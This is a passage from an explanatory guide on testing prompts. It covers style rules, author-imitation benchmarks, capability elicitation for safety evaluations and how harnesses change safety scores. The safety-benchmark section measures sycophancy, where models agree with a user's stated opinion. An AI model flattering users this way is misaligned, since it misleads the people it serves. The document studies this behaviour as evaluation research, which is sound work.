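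Counting the expressions that remain can miss a loss of meaning. The preservation prompt raised from 8% to 23% the share of cases in Mistral-7B's output where a word such as "Kindly" remained but no longer expressed the same deference. Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results, which would be the natural next test. Using a program to constrain the model to copy expressions that must be kept worked better, reducing erasure by 47% on a sample of 200 texts.

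### Turning "be concise" into a testable rule

"Be concise" is one of the most common instructions in style guides, but its effect depends on the model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for a brief answer shortened large models' responses by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' responses by only 15%. The instruction is also too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how short a response must be.

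*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists exact word counts, upper limits and ranges among the good ways to control length. For Dana, who reads on her phone, the team could write "Use at most 120 words." A program can check the word count, but not whether the model cut the right things. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a general reminder to be concise lowered the share of fully correct answers, and several models gave partial answers where they had given complete ones.

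The choice of quality score matters too, because some scores can rise just because responses get shorter. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for only the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88% and improved their quality score. But that score measured overlap with reference answers, most of them very short, so cutting extra words would raise it even if the answer became no more useful. The study also used factual questions with short answers, which is a different task from summarizing a meeting.

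The team can therefore test the rule with two measures. A program counts the words, and someone who missed the meeting tries to answer the five questions prepared earlier, such as when the launch is and what Dana has to do. Suppose 100 held-out meetings give these invented results:

| Instruction about length | Median words | Within 120 words | Questions answered, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226 | 3% | 4.4 |
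| "Be concise." | 151 | 24% | 4.3 |
| "Use at most 120 words." | 112 | 94% | 3.7 |
| The same limit, plus "Cut background before decisions, tasks or deadlines." | 114 | 93% | 4.3 |

"Be concise" makes the summaries shorter, but three quarters are still too long for Dana. The plain limit fixes the length, but the summaries answer an average of 0.7 fewer questions each. Adding instructions on what to cut first recovers most of that loss, so the team should adopt the last version. If the lost answers had come mainly from long meetings, a better rule might allow 120 words for up to four decisions and 20 more for each additional decision.

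Some rules, such as "Sound natural", can't be checked this way by counting words. To test one, a team has to ask readers, ideally by showing them outputs written with and without the rule in the prompt.

### PersonalBench

To make a model write like a particular person, people usually paste in samples of that person's writing or describe the style. Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, tested both approaches on 50 bloggers. For each blogger, a model reduced five posts to neutral summaries of their topics, and Qwen 3 32B wrote a new post from each summary under four conditions, 1,000 texts in all:

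- the topic alone
- five of the author's other posts, with an instruction to match their style
- a written style profile that a model had drawn up from up to ten posts
- the author's posts, posts by three other authors labelled as styles to avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length

The main measure was LUAR, a model that developers trained on Reddit posts to recognise authors. It turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

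similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A second model, GLM-4 32B, acted as judge. It read samples of each author's posts and wrote five yes-or-no questions about style traits, then checked the generated posts for those traits. It also judged whether the same person could have written a generated post and a real one.

| Text compared with the author's posts | Similarity | Traits present | Judged same author |
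|---|---|---|---|
| Model, topic alone | 0.484 | 38.4% | 22% |
| Model, five samples | 0.508 | 43.3% | 31% |
| Model, style profile | 0.502 | 54.2% | 29% |
| Model, samples with contrasts and statistics | 0.494 | 44.7% | 36% |
| Another human author | 0.626 | 39.0% | 7% |
| The same human author | 0.756 | 42.7% | 30% |

By LUAR's measure, two unrelated bloggers wrote more like each other than the model wrote like either. The five samples closed only about 9% of the gap between the bare request's output and the author's own writing. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so that gain is uncertain. A paired analysis of the same authors and topics would have been more precise.

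The guidance had some effect, since a generated post was a little more similar to its target author (0.497) than to a different one (0.459). But posts imitating different authors were far more similar to each other (0.858) than any two humans were. The model seems to have varied its own style slightly for each author instead of adopting theirs.

**Prompts that quote the author.** Sawant first took each writing prompt from the opening sentence of a real post. With these prompts, the judge attributed 50% of the texts from the bare condition to the author, compared with 22% when the prompts were neutral summaries. The quoted sentences had passed on some of the author's vocabulary and punctuation. Adding five samples lowered the trait score by 8.0 percentage points with the quoting prompts but raised it by 4.9 with the neutral ones. A team testing a style guide should check that its baseline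 request doesn't contain text in the house style.

The style profile won clearly on traits, with 54.2%, but not on LUAR. A model wrote the profile by listing an author's noticeable habits, and the judge wrote its questions in much the same way, so the trait score mostly measured whether the generator followed the profile. The real author matched only 42.7% of the traits, which would be strange if the score measured authorship. The questions also changed when the judge wrote them again, and two sets overlapped by the equivalent of fewer than two shared traits out of five.

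The judge's same-author verdicts look no more reliable. They favoured the model's posts with contrasts and statistics (36%) over the real author's own (30%).

Sawant concludes that the model's own style is "architecturally embedded" and that prompting cannot remove it, but the evidence does not support so general a claim. The main generator was a 4-bit compressed version of a 32-billion-weight model, and the blogs date from 1999 to 2004. In a smaller test with GLM-4 as the generator, similarity ranged from 0.417 to 0.576 depending on the method, so the choice of method seems to matter more for some models.

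Format may also explain part of the gap. One real post was a list of links to the blogger's entries from a year earlier. The summary described it as a retrospective on those entries, and the model wrote a reflective essay. That essay would look unlike the blogger's writing even if every sentence had the right tone.

### When samples do help

An earlier study found that writing samples made a large difference. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models write in the style of 400 everyday authors, given either no samples or five. They trained classifiers on the authors' real writing and counted how often the target author was among a classifier's five most likely authors. The percentages below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash and for the authors' own texts.

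| Genre | Number of authors | No samples | Five samples | Author's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 100 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o improved by a similar amount on blogs, from 17.2% to 39.4%. The news scores are high even without samples, probably because each journalist covers particular subjects and the topic summary helps identify them. Increasing the samples from two to ten made little difference.

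The blogs came from the same collection that Sawant used, and the conclusions differ partly because the studies measured different things. The classifier only has to rank the target author above most of the other 99, and a small shift toward that author's style can achieve that even if the text still doesn't closely resemble any human's writing. Samples also helped on a stricter test, which checked whether the same person had written the generated blog post and the real one. They raised GPT-4o's score from 8.2% to 19.4%, but most of the posts still didn't pass as the author's.

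Newer models may do better. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one sample of a person's writing and had the models write personal texts such as apologies and wedding vows. Each of the 81 people in the data had written two texts without help. One served as the sample, and the researchers kept the other for scoring with LUAR.

| Text | Similarity to the held-out text | Share of gap closed |
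|---|---|---|
| Draft by o4-mini, no sample | 0.498 | 0% |
| The same draft, edited by the person | 0.546 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sample | 0.643 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, one sample | 0.649 | 74% |
| The person's other unassisted text | 0.701 | 100% |

This result is far better than PersonalBench's, but it doesn't show how much the sample contributed. The baseline came from a different, older model, and Maier and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 without a sample, so some of the gain may come from the newer models' default style. Comparing each text with a different participant's writing would also help test whether the models imitated the individual, since a model that wrote more like people in general would score higher here too.

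The researchers caught one serious error in their own test. In the first version, the models saw both of a person's texts, and the test scored their output against the average of those same two texts. Holding one text back reduced the models' advantage over human editing from 1.18 to 1.02 standard deviations.

Simply copying the samples can also raise similarity scores. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its similarity to the samples exceeded the level that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and GPT-5.2 never.

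With the simple prompt, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sample, compared with only 58 such matches between two sets of reviews by the same real authors. A more detailed prompt, which gave advice on style and strongly warned against copying, reduced Gemini's matches only to 690. The detailed prompt raised Gemini's success rate from 29% to 36% and Claude's from 2% to 3%, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's from 3% to 0%. For these models, giving long instructions on how to imitate the samples helped little more than giving the samples alone.

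### Prompting and fine-tuning for literary style

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen texts, can change style much more than a prompt does. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared trained writers with models at imitating well-known authors, and gave both the same long prompt. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style written with the help of literature PhD students, and details of what the passage should contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison.

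They report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the two gives

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Values above 1 favour the model. Squaring makes the ratios look more dramatic than the underlying percentages, which the table gives in brackets.

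| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

With prompting alone, the two groups disagreed about quality, as described earlier, and only the trained writers saw a difference in style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing for both quality and style. The groups may have been judging by different criteria. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity, while experts cited narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

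The prompted and fine-tuned conditions differ in more than training, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors. But among the 30 authors in both conditions, readers' preference for the model's style rose with fine-tuning for 29, by a median of 34 percentage points, and their preference for its writing quality rose for 24, by a median of 13 points. Pangram, the AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This fits Anand and colleagues' evidence that post-training creates much of the default style, which further training could undo.

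None of this shows how much the 20 excerpts and the style description helped, because the researchers never ran the models without them. The three prompted models are also old now. Fine-tuning was cheap, at a median of $81 per author including the cost of generating 100,000 words, but it used every book the author had published, while Dana's teammate has a few hundred emails at most.

### Testing a prompt for someone's voice

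Writers' own opinions of whether a text sounds like them can differ from what software detects. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked the 81 people whose data Maier and colleagues used to edit o4-mini's drafts until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The participants considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as texts they had written alone. By LUAR's measure, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' own. The correlation between the participants' ratings and LUAR's was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other.

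Which of them matters depends on the purpose. If the teammate just wants to feel comfortable sending the summaries, the teammate's rating is enough. If colleagues should recognise the voice, the team needs a blind test with those colleagues:

1. Collect messages that the teammate wrote without AI, of the same kind as the planned output. Use some as samples and hold the rest back.
2. Have someone else list the facts for each new message in neutral words, so that the request doesn't contain the teammate's phrasing.
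3. Run the same model with the facts alone, with three samples, and with a written style description.
4. Mix the outputs with real messages by the teammate and by another colleague. Ask people who know the teammate which ones the teammate wrote.
5. Search the outputs for long phrases copied from the samples.
6. Check separately whether each message contains the right facts.

The real messages make the results interpretable. Suppose colleagues attribute to the teammate 80% of the teammate's own messages, 15% of the other colleague's, 20% of the outputs written from facts alone and 45% of those written with samples. The samples have then closed 25 of the 60 percentage points between the facts-only outputs and the teammate's real messages. If colleagues recognise only 25% of the teammate's own messages, the test can't measure the voice, and the team should try longer messages or readers who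 know the teammate better.

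## Comparing bare and prompted scores in capability and safety evaluations

A bare score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks from the task descriptions alone might solve 60% with a better prompt. Overlooking that possibility gives Dana's team slightly worse summaries, but it could cause an evaluator who has to decide whether a model is safe to release to miss a dangerous ability. How much to trust a claim that a model can't do something therefore depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to do it.

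Let S(e) be the model's success rate with a particular prompt, harness and group of settings, e. Testing several of these shows that

ability ≥ the highest S(e) tried so far

The elicitation gap is the difference between that highest rate and the bare model's rate. Lucky guesses, memorised answers and choosing the best of many noisy scores can all raise a measured score above the true rate, so the best method still needs a final run on held-out tasks.

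### Typical, skilled and best known use

How much an evaluator should add to the bare request depends on whose use of the model matters.

| Estimate | What to run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Requests that people really type, in the product they use | What will most users get? |
| Skilled use | A complete request with tested guidance and common tools, after a fixed amount of work, such as a day | What could a competent user get? |
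| Best known use | Every technique that seems likely to help, tuned for this model | What could anyone get with current methods? |

A company choosing an assistant for its staff mostly needs to know how well the model performs in typical use. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know how well it performs when used in the best known way, because a determined person will try more than one prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the evaluator as a stand-in for a user who builds a harness for a dangerous task. A low score indicates a limit on what that user could do only if the evaluator is at least as good as the user at eliciting the ability.

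The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to measure how well a model performs when used in the best known way. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI would ideally repeat the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. In practice, it does the elicitation once, with as many promising techniques as possible. They call the result an estimate of the upper bound, but somebody may find a better method later.

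### Two sets of instructions for evaluators

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist the institute's researchers follow. Before the main experiment, they establish a suitable baseline, decide which type of analysis to run, and do a pilot study. They guard against test material leaking into the tuning, and allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. They also fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could raise the score.

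Researchers at the institute report negative results mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These results also help with interpreting low scores. If a model still fails after twenty reasonable attempts to elicit an ability, it probably lacks that ability, but a single failed attempt is weak evidence.

For question-and-answer tests, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen divide the questions into three sets, one for worked examples, one for choosing among techniques, and one for the final score. They typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades. They also tune the elicitation separately for each model, because some models respond well to worked examples and others are sensitive to temperature.

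METR, a research organisation that tests whether AI agents could act dangerously on their own, published guidelines that cover failures in more detail (METR, 2024). Evaluators first use development tasks to improve the agent, then run the test tasks, read the failures and handle each one according to its cause.

| Cause of failure | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent's code cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
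| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on the development tasks |
| Trade-off: the fix helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and let the remaining failures stand |

Evaluators also look for warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the tuning fitted only the development tasks. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest that the task is ambiguous or that the harness sometimes crashes. In the final report, the evaluators explain each failure and state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve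 it.

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It published the recommendations before running a full evaluation with them, and describes them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

Repairing failures on the test tasks is the riskiest part, because wrongly blaming a failure on a bug raises the score. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and fails 60. If the evaluators wrongly blame bugs for 20 of those failures and rerun the tasks, about 8 will succeed by chance, and the score will rise from 40% to 48%. Counting all 20 as successes would raise it to 60%. METR accepts that wrong classifications can lead to overestimates. That may be tolerable in a safety test, where missing an ability is worse than exaggerating one. But when the aim is to compare a prompt with the bare request, both conditions need exactly the same repairs.

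### The claim of five to twenty times more compute

AISI states that elicitation can bring improvements "comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times". The figure almost certainly comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They ran no experiments of their own but converted published results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with some technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach it, then

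compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

With worked examples, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights scored higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, than the 175-billion-weight model did without them. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size. The worked examples therefore helped the smaller model at least as much as increasing its training compute about 26 times (175 / 6.7) would have.

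| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | SuperGLUE | More than 26 |
| Worked examples | PhysicalQA and CoQA | About 2 |
| Examples with written reasoning | Two sets of maths problems | About 9 |
| Training to follow instructions | Instruction following | More than 3,900 |
| Training to follow instructions | Many other language tests | None |

Davidson and colleagues wrote that most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in computing would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Epoch AI, a research group that collaborated on the paper, summarised this as "5 to 20x", but the paper gave both figures as minimums, not as the ends of a range. Most of the techniques also go beyond prompting by using further training, tools, or a choice among many answers.

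The evidence for the two prompting methods has its own problems. The multiples depend on which model sizes were available, and the 9 is just the ratio between PaLM models with 540 and 62 billion weights. Those comparisons used only base models, which often handle a bare request badly, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from written reasoning in more recent models. A gain of 5 on one test doesn't mean the technique is as useful overall as five times the training.

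METR (2024) tested this more directly with GPT-4. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. In a simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, even with a demonstration in its prompt. The post-trained version from June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then revised the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

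OpenAI's post-training therefore improved performance about three times as much as METR's later work did. The gain was roughly the same as from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. Both figures are approximate, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and had limited means of training GPT-4 further. Still, anyone who uses a post-trained model already has the largest part of the improvement. "Five to twenty times" is a poor estimate of what a prompt adds to a model today, though it may fairly describe what all these techniques could do for the models of 2023. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* sensibly recommends testing performance directly on the relevant tasks instead of relying on compute equivalents.

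### How much the harness changes the score

METR also tried two publicly available harnesses with the same version of GPT-4, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple one. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, examined such differences with newer models. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which have to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each, in three harnesses:

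- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a team harness, in which the same model plays a planner, an actor and a rater who can send the work back
- a plan-first harness, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out

The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's programming interface.

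| Model | ReAct | Team | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's main result is the 28-point gap between Opus's scores in its best and worst harnesses. Counting the spoiled runs as failures would cut the gap to 14 points. Much of the gap may also come from tools, because the ReAct harness had a different web tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's scores in them differ by about 1 point.

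Even with identical tools, the way a harness organised the work affected some models' scores. Haiku scored 26 points lower in the plan-first harness than in the team harness, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. A company that chose between the two by testing them on Gemini would have picked the worse one for Haiku.

Starace concludes that stronger models don't necessarily depend less on the harness, since the full gap on the harder questions was about as large for Opus as for Haiku. With identical tools, however, stronger Claude models did seem to depend less on it, as the gap shrank from 26 points for Haiku to about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini's 11-point gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to the harness. All five models ran with built-in reasoning switched off, and the differences could well be smaller with it on, just as the harness helped GPT-5.4 less at higher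 reasoning effort in the regular-expression experiment.

A published score therefore measures a model and its harness together, which is why *SkillsBench* lists results for each combination of the two. Running even one alternative harness, as Starace suggests, shows whether a score depends heavily on the harness.

### Why safety scores don't give a lower bound

A success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task. In a safety test, a failure in one configuration, such as a biased answer, shows that the model has a fault, but a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour with another prompt or harness.

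*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four safety benchmarks. These cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered either directly or in one of three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

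| Configuration | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Second copy of the model as critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

The map-reduce harness has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. Most of the test questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 originally had options, but at most five of the prompts for any one part still included them. When Gringras put the options back on a set of 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 recovered 40% and Llama 4 recovered none. For at least some models, then, much of the apparent loss of safety came from the missing answer options.

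The answer format also mattered without any splitting. In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without the options.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program read the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. They were large enough to change which model ranked first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, with 57.1%, while Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in open answers, with 75.0%. Neither format is obviously right, though open answers are closer to what ordinary users see.

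Averages hid some large effects. Under map-reduce, Opus's score for avoiding sycophancy fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The critic harness, which prompts a critic to look for biased, unsafe or incorrect responses, barely changed the overall average but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

Another experiment suggests that such instructions can lower accuracy by themselves. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and varied only how insistently the prompts asked for a review of bias. On 300 questions, the most insistent version lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Models increasingly replied that they couldn't tell, even when the passage gave the answer. A guideline meant to make answers safer can therefore make them less accurate, and a team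 would notice only if its test included questions with a definite answer.

### Whether heavy prompting measures the prompter

If an expert spends three weeks on a prompt, the score may reflect the expert's ability rather than the model's. In the extreme case, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out, anyone can reach 100% by putting the correct answers in the prompt. That score plainly doesn't reflect the model's ability, and it can't be used to predict how the model would do on new questions.

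METR's guidelines give a workable rule that evaluators may add facts and advice useful across all the tasks, such as the current date or an explanation of how the tools work, but not hints specific to one task. If a model fails because it lacks such a hint, the failure counts. In a test of meeting summaries for Dana's team, the prompt could define "parked" but couldn't mention that the launch moved to 21 March. Held-out tasks help enforce the rule.

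When assessing risk, it matters little whether the model or the prompt writer deserves credit for a result. Once a prompt works on new tasks, other people can copy it and get similar results without the writer's skill. But a novice can't copy the corrections of an expert who corrects the model at every turn, so a result obtained that way belongs in the estimate for skilled use, with a description of the expert's help.

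Uneven prompting effort distorts comparisons between models. Starace notes that METR, in a later study of how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the others. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, which is sound for each figure alone. But if one model's bound comes from weeks of work and another's from an afternoon, the gap between them partly reflects the difference in effort. It is fairer to give each model the same number of hours and drafts. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt may suit the model its author used.

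Running the finished prompt on a much weaker model is another useful check. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the prompt probably contains most of the solution.

### What papers test and leave out

Readers can judge how much a score understates a model only if the paper describes the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract such details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields between 2022 and 2026. They compared each paper's best model with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

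The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. But most papers didn't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the tests were run earlier than that, the best model available at the time was weaker and the true gap is smaller. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

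By the audit's count, GPT-3.5 or an older model was the best model used in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025. Only 174 of the 810 named such a model explicitly. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

The evidence that papers omit test details is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap. Of 524 papers with readable full text that tested a reasoning-capable model, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on, and 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model or more elicitation, and readers can't tell from a paper that omits these settings.

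### What to publish beside a score

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the model version, the date, reasoning, tools and sampling settings. A comparison of bare and prompted scores needs a few more. Anyone who publishes one should include:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether it ran through a chat product or a programming interface
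- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, the worked examples and any prompts that the harness sends between turns
- the harness's code and version, the tools it offers, and the information it passes to each call
- the settings for reasoning effort, temperature, token limits and number of attempts
- the tuning effort for each model and each condition, in hours and drafts, along with the techniques that failed
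- the scores for the careless request and the minimal complete request on the same held-out tasks, with the paired difference and its confidence interval
- the answer format, the scoring program or the judge's prompt, and the rules for errors and reruns
- the output and score for each task, unless publishing them would be dangerous or spoil the test for later models; by reading raw answers beside their scores, Gringras discovered that a scoring bug had created a false gap of 48 percentage points
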